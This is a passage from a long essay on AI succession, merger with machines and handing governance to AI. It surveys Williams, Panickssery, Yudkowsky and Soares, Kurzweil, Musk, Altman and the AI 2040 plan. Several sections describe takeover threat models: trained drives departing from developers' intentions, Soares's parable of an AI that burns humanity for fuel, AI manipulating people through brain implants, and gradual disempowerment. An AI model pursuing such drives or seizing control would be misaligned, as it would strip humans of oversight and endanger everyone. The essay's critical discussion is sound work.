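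This principle covers a machine only if the machine has interests, which probably requires that it can feel. If it can, then someone who tormented it for fun because it was not human would be doing what Singer condemns. But letting machines replace humanity goes far beyond treating them decently, just as a farmer can stop hurting his pigs without giving them his farm. Machines that nobody has built also have no interests to neglect, whereas billions of living people have an interest in staying alive and having a say in their future, and equal consideration protects them too. Page's charge would be stronger if machines already existed that could suffer or flourish far more than humans, and if people had a duty to maximise total wellbeing, which is disputed.

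### Williams and "The Human Prejudice"

The British philosopher Bernard Williams went further and defended favouring humans simply because they are human. He wrote *The Human Prejudice* near the end of his life, with animals rather than machines in mind. He denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. But humans are important to one another, he argued, and that is enough to explain why people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building do everything they can to rescue them, without asking what they are like.

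Williams disagreed with critics who say that preferring humans for no further reason is a prejudice like racism. Racists who had to justify themselves seldom cited race alone. They made false claims about intelligence or morals, which helped to keep the system going. People who say "it's a human being" offer it openly as a reason and don't need to hide it behind another. Williams also asked why Singer's preferred criteria, such as self-awareness and rationality, should count when being human does not. People value those qualities, but they value human beings too, and without a cosmic point of view nobody can say that self-awareness is simply better. Successionists who want intelligence to replace species as the test of worth face the same question.

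Williams then imagined the arrival of benevolent aliens who were much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They would painlessly rid people of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist in the name of humanity. The resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, which Williams considered an ethical idea that people already use. Next, Williams supposed that the aliens might conclude that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. Collaborators who balked at this could not be sure they weren't giving in to one more self-serving prejudice. He wrote that the only question left seemed to be "Which side are you on?"

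This objection works only for people who find the ending unacceptable. It would not persuade the AI researcher who told Sigal Samuel of Vox that he was "okay with" human extinction. Williams's aliens simply arrive, but people can still decide whether to build the machines, and that difference helps the resisters.

Philosophers who side with animals have criticized the essay harshly. One called it "a profound disappointment" in *Bernard Williams, A Reminiscence*. Julian Savulescu objected that Williams ignored how arbitrary species membership is and underestimated speciesism's likeness to racism. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defended Williams against Savulescu and Singer. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* raise what may be the simplest difficulty. People admire some group loyalties and condemn others, so anyone defending loyalty to the species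 has to explain why it is admirable.

A remark by Williams suggests an answer, though he did not develop it. He observed that many people oppose such loyalties in dominant groups but accept them, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate pigs, but they would be weaker than a superintelligence, and their loyalty would then serve to protect them rather than to excuse what they do to others. Someone can therefore think Williams was wrong about farm animals and right about machine heirs. This defence would not extend to people who kept conscious machines as slaves.

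### Replacing one's family with better people

Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, makes a more personal case for human partiality. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she rejects the same exchange for humanity. She thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low, but she would turn down even a successor that worked exactly as its makers hoped.

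The comparison is most persuasive when applied to people now alive and the children they hope to have. It weakens for people further in the future, because people love particular relatives, and hardly anyone feels that way about whoever will be alive in the year 100,000.

One reader replied that people shouldn't automatically act on an inborn preference, since they are also born with an urge to hurt those who oppose them. This is right, but most people who reflect on both decide to keep their love for their family and not their urge to hurt rivals. The reader's other point, that people can love beings who are not their kin and might one day love a machine as they love a grandchild, is harder to answer. For anyone who did, the family comparison would no longer count against machine heirs. The reader wanted to meet any such successor before even considering it.

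Panickssery doesn't think everyone is obliged to share her preference. She wrote that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She expects most people to want their descendants to exist, and hopes to work with them to prevent humanity's end. Her case therefore depends on how many people share her preference, which someone who believes in objective value would consider irrelevant.

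### Value to someone

Samuel reached a similar position in her Vox essay by arguing that value is "always value to someone", rather than something that comes from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves. When Dan Faggella asks whether AI could carry the flame of consciousness further than people can, she would ask who gains by it.

A conscious AI would be valuable to itself, so Samuel's claim does not rank humans above it. But the claim does remove the scale on which successionists rank the AI above humans. That is a good answer to Ginevra Lily Davis and Guillaume Verdon, who appeal to what the universe is for or where it is heading. It is less effective against someone who says only that happiness is good and suffering bad. The teaching notes on Williams treat the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics that needs no cosmic observer, and a successionist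 could treat the goodness of machine happiness the same way. Samuel would then have to add that nobody loses anything if happy beings never come into existence, which philosophers have argued about for decades.

### Dignity, and how fixed a human being is

Pope Leo XIV defended human dignity in his 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal teaching letter. In a passage that Samuel quoted, he warned that new forms of dehumanisation threaten that dignity in the age of AI, and spoke of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". In Catholic teaching, people have this dignity because God made them in his image, so they cannot lose it by being slower or less clever than a machine. By this argument, handing the world to machines would be wrong even if they were conscious, posed no danger and ran it well.

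Leo and Williams would both resist succession, but they would disagree about nearly all their reasons. Williams thought the belief that humans matter to the cosmos was a relic of an enchanted world, and he named the doctrine that God became a man as one of its sources. People who don't share the Pope's faith need some other basis for human dignity. Religious belief can also make people calm about succession instead of resistant to it. A contributor to a 2023 collection by Imagining the Digital Future reasoned that an all-powerful creator made humans for a purpose, so nobody could build a machine strong enough to undo it. People who believe that prediction have little reason to campaign against succession.

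Samuel wants a new humanism and thinks responses like the Pope's are not enough. She says the usual pro-human position finds value in certain fixed traits of present-day people, and allows technology to cure disease but not to enhance the species. She objects that humans have never been fixed. Farming changed their diet and reshaped their jaws, and algorithms are now reshaping their attention. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh and herself a committed humanist, calls the old position "the naive version of humanism".

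The objection is strongest against people who base dignity on abilities. If reason or language makes humans special, then a machine that reasons and talks may qualify while a human infant may not. Dignity that comes from God doesn't depend on anatomy, but Catholics still face Samuel's practical question of how much people may alter themselves.

Vallor is also critical of the successionists. In an interview excerpted in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she said that people were lonelier, more tired and less certain about the future than ever, and so found it hard to have faith in one another. She blamed the breakdown of institutions and local networks of care. She thinks the resulting anti-humanism is a symptom of that breakdown, though some people treat it as a more enlightened frame of mind. She may be right about the mood, but explaining why people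 lose faith in humanity doesn't show that they are wrong to lose it. Her explanation also may not apply to Moravec, who seems to have reached his view out of enthusiasm for robots.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on an heir that keeps nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would accept some non-human futures. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, written for the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values unlike their own. They think that humanity should build superintelligence someday and that a future locked into 21st-century values would be dystopian. They object to building it soon with present methods because they think such an AI would kill everyone and then make nothing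 worth having.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with how developers build AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system performs well in training, but nobody writes its goals into it. The resulting drives may fit the developers' wishes during training and depart from them afterwards. A superintelligence would then pursue those drives with all the matter and energy it could seize. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, Yudkowsky and Soares see little reason to expect it to want a universe full of other flourishing minds.

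Soares illustrated this in 2023 with a parable in which engineers reassure themselves that their AI will value complex things. It becomes superintelligent, burns every human for fuel, and does the same to young alien civilisations around other stars. Then it fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures act out drives left over from its training. The shows are complex, since no two puppets ever speak the same words, but nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings. The parable is a reply to anyone who would settle for intelligence or complexity in an heir. It also bears on the researcher who thought the human spirit would live on in models trained on human writing, since the puppets preserve traces of humanity but have no value.

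A tolerant person might still ask why an AI's tastes should count for less than human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that most possible minds would not be tolerant in return. An AI that took control first could prevent any other civilisation from arising within its reach, so people who want a varied and strange future can't start by giving such a mind all the power. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept a few such minds in a distant, well-guarded future.

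*Book Review*, a sympathetic account of the book, says the thesis applies to superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, and adds a "probably" before "dies". Lawfare was more critical and listed three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The claim that such an AI would be no heir also requires that the drives it gets from training include nothing good, which doesn't follow from nobody being able to predict them. A model trained on human writing might pick up some real concern for others, and a future with half of what people value in it would not be worthless. The parable shows that a worthless successor is possible, but not how likely one is.

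Yudkowsky and Soares are in some ways closer to Faggella than to Panickssery. Faggella would reject the puppet-maker too, because it feels nothing. Unlike him, they want minds that do feel to live alongside humans or their descendants, and they think nobody yet knows how to build one. If engineers learned how, Yudkowsky and Soares might help build it. Panickssery would still refuse to let it take humanity's place.

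### The Statement on Superintelligence

People who disagree this much about the distant future can still agree that nobody should build superintelligence soon. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, launched a campaign for this position. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so.

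The sentence gives no reason for the ban, but a paragraph above it lists several, including economic obsolescence, disempowerment, the loss of freedom and dignity, extinction and threats to national security. Any one of these could have led a person to sign. The first names on the list included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

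The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders among the signatories, and judged them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The centre had organised its own well-known letter on extinction risk in 2023. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported on the new statement when it had just over 29,000 signatures. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Anyone can sign, so the total is a poor measure of public opinion. The range of signatories is more informative, because Bannon and Rice rarely sign the same demand.

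Unlike Joy's relinquishment, the ban comes with conditions for lifting it. Hugo de Garis's Terrans would never accept such conditions. The sentence leaves out who would enforce the ban and how anyone would measure consensus. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended this vagueness in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. He thought it useful to make it widely known that people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, even without a specific policy to propose.

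The word "controllably" in the conditions rules out Faggella's worthy successor, however wise, because a machine that determined the future by itself would not be under control. The demand for public support also makes Richard Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary somewhat more concrete. Signatories could still disagree once both conditions were met. Some want AI to remain a tool forever, while Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will eventually step back and let new kinds of minds grow freely.

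### The reply that humans have always changed

Sutton has called it arrogant to think that the human form should last for ever. In a talk quoted on the If Anyone Builds It website, he asked his audience whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, given that humans had succeeded many predecessors of their own. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that people should not resist succession even though the machines might "displace us from existence". It is fair to say that the people of a million years ago were not *Homo sapiens*, and that nobody today can dictate what their descendants will be a million years from now. Samuel accepts this, which is why she wants a new humanism and not a return to the old one.

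The reply is an objection to preserving the present human form, but few people in this dispute want that. It also depends on equating gradual change in a species with displacement by machines. A species changes over many generations as parents raise children slightly different from themselves, and nobody has to be removed, whereas people displaced by machines lose the future that they or their children would have had. Early humans may have displaced their rivals, but that hardly justifies doing it again.

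Concern for the freedom of later generations is, if anything, a reason to wait. They can repeal a ban on superintelligence, but they could not undo human extinction or take back power from a machine far more capable than themselves. A successionist could answer that every century without greater minds is a century of lost value, but this again assumes that people owe the universe as much value as possible.

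Panickssery accepts gradual change as long as each generation endorses the next and no generation is replaced. Readers asked whether she would accept a faster version, in which she and her family are copied into a computer and their descendants evolve there at enormous speed. She thought this might be acceptable if the copies were faithful and lived equally real lives, because she values her children for themselves and not as a step towards a better being. She was unsure about editing her own genes one by one until she became like her own remote descendant, but leaned towards yes if she could reflect on every step. One reader suggested that people differ mainly in their "comfortable speed" of change.

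Her condition still allows a result she would dislike. Another reader pointed out that most people might eventually regard having an unenhanced child as abuse. Each generation could then endorse the next, as she asks, while a minority who wanted ordinary children lost the right to have them.

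## The case for merging with machines

A third position is that nobody has to choose between humans and machines, because people can become the machines. Panickssery's readers came close to this view when they asked about families copied into computers. Many who hold it are transhumanists, members of a movement to extend and change human bodies and minds through technology. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, who debated Joy on television in 2001. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have since helped found companies that aim to connect humans to machines.

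### Kurzweil's timetable

In *Will My PC Be Smarter Than I Am?*, an article for *Time* magazine, Kurzweil (2000) argued that a computer with human-level intelligence would soon far exceed it, because machines can copy what they learn. A person who has learned French cannot download it to a friend, but a computer could pass a new skill to billions of other computers at once. Kurzweil wanted people to have the same advantage.

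He expected it to come from nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells. By 2030 billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan its connections from inside, and engineers would use the scans to build machines that work as brains do. Nanobots could also stay in the brain, communicate by radio and add to its 100 trillion connections. People would inject or swallow them, and could order them to leave. After 2050, he thought, there would be no clear line between human and computer. Some minds would be greatly expanded brains and others artificial copies.

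Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting its connections:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 20 million billion calculations a second

That is 200 times Moravec's figure. But Kurzweil thought computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, so a 200-fold difference would delay the machines by only about 8 to 12 years. He later predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence in 2029 (Forbes, 2009) and that humans would fully merge with them in 2045 (Mind Matters, *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil*).

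These dates depend on two different kinds of progress. Faster chips bring the machines closer, but merger also needs devices that can work safely inside a living brain, and medicine has never advanced as fast as chips. If superior machines arrive on time but the nanobots are decades late, people will have to live alongside those machines with no way of merging with them.

### Musk and the slow human

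Musk founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016 because he feared such a gap. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying, "Even under a benign AI, we will be left behind." He thinks the main problem is how slowly people communicate. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that the average person puts out less than one bit a second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. A token carries more than one bit, but correcting this would hardly affect his argument. Computers can exchange a trillion bits a second, and to an AI working at that speed, he said, listening to a human would be "like talking to a tree".

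Musk repeated the comparison to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV in September 2026. According to 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) ("Betting the next ten years on human bandwidth"), he said that human communication peaks at about 100 bits a second and that anything that speeds it up would improve alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

By these figures, a computer communicates ten billion times as fast as a person at their best. Musk told Fridman that implants might reach a million bits a second in about five years. Even then, the computer would be a million times faster. A faster connection also doesn't give anyone more thoughts to send. Musk admitted that squeezing ideas into a few words may help people find what matters in them, and that people would probably become more long-winded with a faster link.

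His claim about alignment holds for an AI that is trying to find out what people want. But an AI that doesn't care what they want would also gain access to their brains. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an enthusiastic 2017 account on Wait But Why, warned that a hacker might use a brain interface to change someone's thoughts or vote without their knowing. A hostile superintelligence could presumably do this better than a human hacker.

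### What implants can do in 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance described how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. When Arbaugh intends to move, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons and software turns it into cursor movements, so he can play chess and browse the web.

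More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by November 2026, when American regulators allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage test of whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, noted that the implant does not cure paralysis or restore movement or sensation. Besides moving cursors, it has let a participant steer an electric wheelchair by thought, which Neuralink showed in July 2026, and the company is also studying control of a robotic arm, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) ("Behind the 42 billion valuation"). Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, reported that in another trial an implant turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

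These are remarkable results for people who cannot move or speak, but they are a long way from merger. Arbaugh's implant does the work of his hand on the mouse, and he still uses AI through a computer, as other people do, although Vance presented him as someone with AI "fused right into his brain". Musk acknowledged in September that present devices fall far short of the link he wants, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026). In 2017 he told Wait But Why that people without disabilities might be using implants in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. The futurist Ramez Naam told the same writer that it might take 50 years.

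### Altman's best case

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman made a different argument for merger. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, he wrote, they will come into conflict, so people and AI should form one team whose members care about one another. He called this "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative, he wrote, was for humans to be a boot loader for AI, in Musk's phrase, and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He left out the possibility that people might decide not to build superintelligence, because he thought nobody could stop its development.

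Altman used the word "merge" very loosely. It could mean putting electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He believed the merge had already begun, since phones told people what to do and social media feeds determined how they felt, and he admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet himself. These are examples of machines steering people, so they are a weak argument for merging with them. Close friendship with a chatbot also wouldn't settle whether the person or the chatbot was in charge.

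Altman sounded calmer by 2025, when he predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the merge would happen slowly, and that some people would probably "plug in" while many others went on living much as before. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company Altman had co-founded to develop faster brain interfaces (OpenAI, *Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). The round raised about $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

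His 2025 forecast weakens his 2017 argument. If many people never plug in, merging leaves at least two groups with very unequal powers, and they could end up in the same conflict that merging was supposed to prevent.

### One neuron at a time

Merging completely would leave a person with no living brain, so it is worth wanting only if people can survive the change. Moravec thought a person could probably survive the replacement of every part of their body and brain. A thought experiment illustrates his reasoning.

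A surgeon replaces one neuron in your brain with an artificial one that responds to every signal exactly as the old one did. Its neighbours receive the same signals as before, so you go on saying and doing what you would have said and done anyway. Neurons die throughout life without turning anyone into somebody else, and it is hard to believe that this one mattered more. The surgeon replaces a second neuron, then a third. After about 100 billion replacements you have no living neurons, but you still tell the same jokes and recognise your children. The argument that you have survived has three steps:

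1. Replacing a single neuron never turns you into a different person.
2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
3. So the person at the end of the series is the same person as the one at the beginning.

If the first step is true, people can survive without living tissue, and replacing flesh with something else is not by itself a reason to object to merger. But the first step resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. A person might also cease to exist gradually, even if no single operation ended their existence.

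John Searle, the philosopher who told Kurzweil that robots could not be conscious, took this possibility seriously. He imagined a patient whose experience shrinks as the chips go in, while their mouth keeps saying that all is well. The philosopher David Chalmers found this hard to accept, because halfway through, the patient would be thinking clearly yet be completely wrong about their own experience. I think most readers will find Chalmers's view more plausible, but no outside test could settle the matter, because the patient would behave the same either way.

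The thought experiment also doesn't show whether a person would survive the kind of merger Kurzweil and Musk want, which would add new abilities. In the experiment, each artificial neuron does exactly what the old one did, so the person at the end is no cleverer than at the beginning and no better able to keep up with AI.

### Why a copy is harder

Suppose that a machine scans your brain and runs a copy of it on a computer, leaving you unharmed. The copy remembers your childhood and believes that it is you. But you are still in the chair, and if you die the next day, the copy's survival is little comfort. The second step of the replacement argument now counts against the idea that you survive as the copy. If you were the same person as both the copy and the one in the chair, those two would be the same person. They plainly aren't, since one of them can be in pain while the other is not.

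Many proposals for copying a brain would destroy the original, leaving only the copy to claim to be you. But it is difficult to see how killing the original could make the copy any more you. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is whether someone in the future carries on your memories, intentions and character, not whether that person is strictly you. People who accept his argument can welcome a copy, even though those who reject it will see the copy as a very accurate memorial to someone who has died.

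Moravec gave a brief but vivid example of the difficulty. He suggested that voters might let a person who wanted to become a machine and leave Earth also leave behind a copy, psychologically altered to prefer staying. Both would remember making the decision. Altman evidently finds the idea of copying attractive. According to Torres, he signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised after death.

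Gradual replacement leaves only one candidate for being you if the surgeon throws the old neurons away. If someone kept them all and put them back together, the reassembled brain would have a strong claim to be you, and the artificial one would look much more like a copy.

### How much of the human is left

The main objection to merger is that it too would end the human species. In an October 2026 article, Émile Torres argued that the "posthumans" whom Altman and others hope to become would take over from biological humanity. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly argued that humanity would disappear completely in the outcome Altman regards as good.

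Kurzweil's own forecast strengthens the objection. Looking ahead to 2045, he told the chip company Qualcomm in a 2012 interview that the nonbiological part of a person would be a billion times greater than the biological part. The biological brain would then make up about as small a share of the mind as 100 neurons do of a brain today. In 2000 he had reassured readers that they could order the nanobots to leave, but for someone with such a mind, that would be close to suicide. If the biological part died instead, the rest might hardly notice, and it would be fair to ask whether the human had merged with a machine or a machine had slowly replaced the human.

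Defenders of merger can reply that what matters is whether the person continues, even if the tissue doesn't. An adult knows far more than they did at three, but nobody says that the adult has displaced the child. Adding to a mind doesn't destroy what was there, however large the addition. Defenders can also draw on Musk, who told Fridman that the cortex, which does the thinking, is much cleverer than the limbic system, which supplies hunger and desire, yet spends most of its effort trying to satisfy it. Humans might similarly be a "source of will" for AI. Neuroscientists would object to such a neat division of the brain, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a small part of a system can direct a much larger one.

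So the size of the biological share matters less than whether the person's memories, attachments and aims still guide the merged mind. If they do, the person has grown, as a child does. If the artificial part would pursue the same ends without them, the person no longer influences those ends, and a machine has in effect succeeded a human. Competition makes this second outcome more likely, because a merged mind that stopped consulting its slow human part would act faster than its rivals and, if Moravec was right about free markets, would tend to outbid them.

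Continuity doesn't help people who don't merge, and Torres's more troubling argument is about them. Torres distinguished a "replacement view", on which posthumans should take humanity's place, from a "coexistence view", on which the two live side by side. Torres thought coexistence wholly implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would keep using up resources that posthumans wanted.

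That conclusion is too strong, since people support many relatives who are of no use to them, and the first posthumans would have parents and friends who had stayed human. Moravec expected former humans to remain decent, asking why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. But he also thought that those who stayed too long on Earth might routinely be eaten, with someone else using their matter and useful thoughts. Coexistence would depend on the merged keeping their goodwill for as long as ordinary humans existed.

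### Who could take part

The promise that people can become the machines is worth little to people who can't afford it. Musk described Neuralink's long-term aim as "a sort of democratization of intelligence" in an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, and Altman's 2025 essay called for superintelligence to be cheap and widely available. Neither aim comes with a price or a plan for paying it. Unlike a phone, an implant also requires surgery, and billions of people have no access to safe surgery.

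Cheap implants would also be hard to refuse in practice, even if everyone were formally free to do so. A person who declined might lose their job once most of their colleagues could think faster. Moravec wanted to protect people who stayed human, so he would have sent the converted away from Earth, with a severance payment large enough to settle in space, and allowed only modest enhancement to those who remained. This would protect ordinary people only for as long as they could enforce it against beings far more capable than themselves.

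### What people think of brain chips

Most Americans expect both problems. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 57% said that widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would widen the gap between higher and lower earners, while 10% said it would narrow the gap. Six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip. Pew surveyed 10,260 adults between 1 and 7 November 2021, according to *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology* in Becker's Hospital Review.

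The survey asked about computer chips in the brain that would let people "more quickly and accurately process information". Among respondents, 56% said widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% said it would be a good idea, and 31% were unsure. When asked about themselves, 78% said they would not want such a chip and 20% said they would. Among highly religious people, 81% said the chips would be meddling with nature and crossing a line, compared with half of those with low religious commitment.

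Medical uses were far more popular. Some 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move, and 64% favoured them for mental decline in old age. Only 25% favoured using them to search the internet by thought, and 42% were opposed. The public therefore supports Neuralink's current work but, on the whole, rejects Musk's long-term hopes for it.

When Pew asked a similar question in 2016, 66% said they would not want a chip and 32% said they would, as McKnight's Senior Living reported. Opposition may have grown between 2016 and 2021, but some of the change could come from the wording, because the earlier survey first gave people a short scenario about a surgically implanted chip that would greatly improve their concentration. Both surveys also came before Arbaugh's operation. Pew's *Computer chips in human brains* (2024), published just after the operation, relied on the 2021 figures.

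Neither survey included a question about whether people would want to become mostly machine. The closest evidence is from 2021, when 59% of respondents said brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. People could do that with Kurzweil's first nanobots, but not with the mostly machine mind he expected by 2045.

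## The case for letting AI govern while humans live on

Merger appeals to people who doubt that ordinary humans could keep control of a superintelligence. Others share that doubt but would leave human bodies and brains as they are and let AI govern, while people lived on under it, in comfort if all went well. This position, called handover, became the subject of a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026 under the name "handoverism".

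### Handover and delegation

People often delegate decisions that they can take back. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates can repeal the law, and a pilot who lets the autopilot fly the plane can touch the controls. After a handover to AI, people could no longer take control back without intolerable harm. In the passage that alarmed Bill Joy, Theodore Kaczynski described a society so dependent on its machines that it could not survive turning them off. Such a society would have undergone a handover even if its laws still put human ministers in charge. The harm from taking control back may grow slowly as people forget how to do the work themselves.

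A complete handover is one form of succession, since AI would then shape the future. But its supporters usually want it for what the machines would do for people, while successionists value the machines for their own sake. Supporters of a handover would have no reason to want it if they learned that AI would govern badly, whereas Hugo de Garis wanted his artilects even if they killed everyone.

Some supporters back the idea only reluctantly. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalled that soon after she moved to San Francisco, a man building AI at one of the big companies told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". He thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no other option once it arrived. He feared human extinction more than AI rule.

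### Alexander's godlike AI

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea more warmly in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". He treated the state as a provider of services, which AI may come to automate. If a state does nothing else, people can judge an AI government as they judge a water company, by quality and price. But a state also decides what people owe one another, and citizens who dislike its decisions can vote the government out. People may want to keep that vote even if they are happy with the services.

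Alexander set out five versions of handover, from limited arrangements to one he titled "God", which Teslo took to be his favourite. In that version, people have built a godlike AI and are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and he suggested asking it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

There is a simple argument for such an open instruction. Suppose people rank all possible futures by their value, V, and a fully aligned AI ranks them in exactly the same way. Any restriction leaves the AI with a smaller set of futures to choose from, and the best future in a smaller set cannot beat the best in a larger set that contains it:

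if S is part of T, then max V over S ≤ max V over T

If human self-government were best, the AI would see this and leave people in charge. So nobody would lose anything by removing the restriction.

The argument fails if the AI ranks futures even slightly differently from people, because the larger set open to an unrestricted AI also contains futures that it would rank highly and people would hate. Restrictions protect people in case the AI is wrongly judged to be aligned. The whole proposal depends on establishing that the AI is benevolent, and Teslo asked how anyone could ever do that.

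The argument also assumes that it does not matter who chooses. Someone who values self-government may prefer a future chosen by people over an otherwise identical one arranged by an AI. The AI could respect that preference by letting people choose, but they would then be governing themselves with its permission.

Other supporters compare government with driving. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) summarised their reasoning that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less. By the same reasoning, if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in charge. The comparison works for tasks where people agree on what counts as success, such as reducing crashes, but people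 disagree about how to weigh liberty against safety, or the old against the young. A self-driving car also goes where its passenger tells it to, so the comparison supports delegating tasks to AI much better than it supports handing over control.

### A decade's delay, then handover

Teslo considered *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July, they called its "Plan A" a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

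Under the delay described in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan also relies on deterrence through a threat to the computers that AI needs, which *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, he hoped the extra decade would provide time to solve alignment, a wide distribution of AI's benefits, and protection against a few people gaining unprecedented power.

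The plan appeals to people who are wary of AI partly because they fear concentrated power. Its proponents think that even if a company won the race and aligned its AI, a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. Someone who expects that may prefer a slow transfer of power to AIs that many countries have inspected.

*AI 2040 Plan A* describes the world after superintelligence in its epilogue. In an online discussion, a co-author wrote that in practice "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point". The epilogue nevertheless gives concrete arrangements to show what the AIs' solutions might look like. Everyone receives a ticket worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and rules forbid slavery and torture wherever people settle. A supplement to the plan acknowledges that advanced AI might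 have to work out exactly what those rules cover, since nobody has a precise account of which experiences count as bad. People would own the stars, but AI might in effect do much of the governing by deciding what the laws mean.

The author conceded that AIs good enough at philosophy for this job might be very hard to build, and wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully. The plan addresses it mostly by giving many people years to work with AIs of roughly human ability before anything stronger exists.

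Readers in the discussion raised other difficulties. One expected religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and expected the practice to spread as people competed to show loyalty, until everyone in whole regions of space had permanently fixed their beliefs. Another wanted more attention to coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they had thought for much longer. A person who had thought for a thousand years might be a stranger to their present self, and one suggested fix was to ask what that later self would do if it were trying to help the present one. A third reader argued that uncertainty should make people favour plans they can amend, and objected to publishing all research because nobody could take it back. That argument applies even more strongly against handover.

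### When institutions stop needing people

People might also lose control without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described how small improvements in AI could bring this about, without a sudden leap in ability or machines plotting to seize power. It argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to miss because every advanced society so far has depended on human work.

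The economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the buyer has earned one too. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and their wishes as customers count for less.

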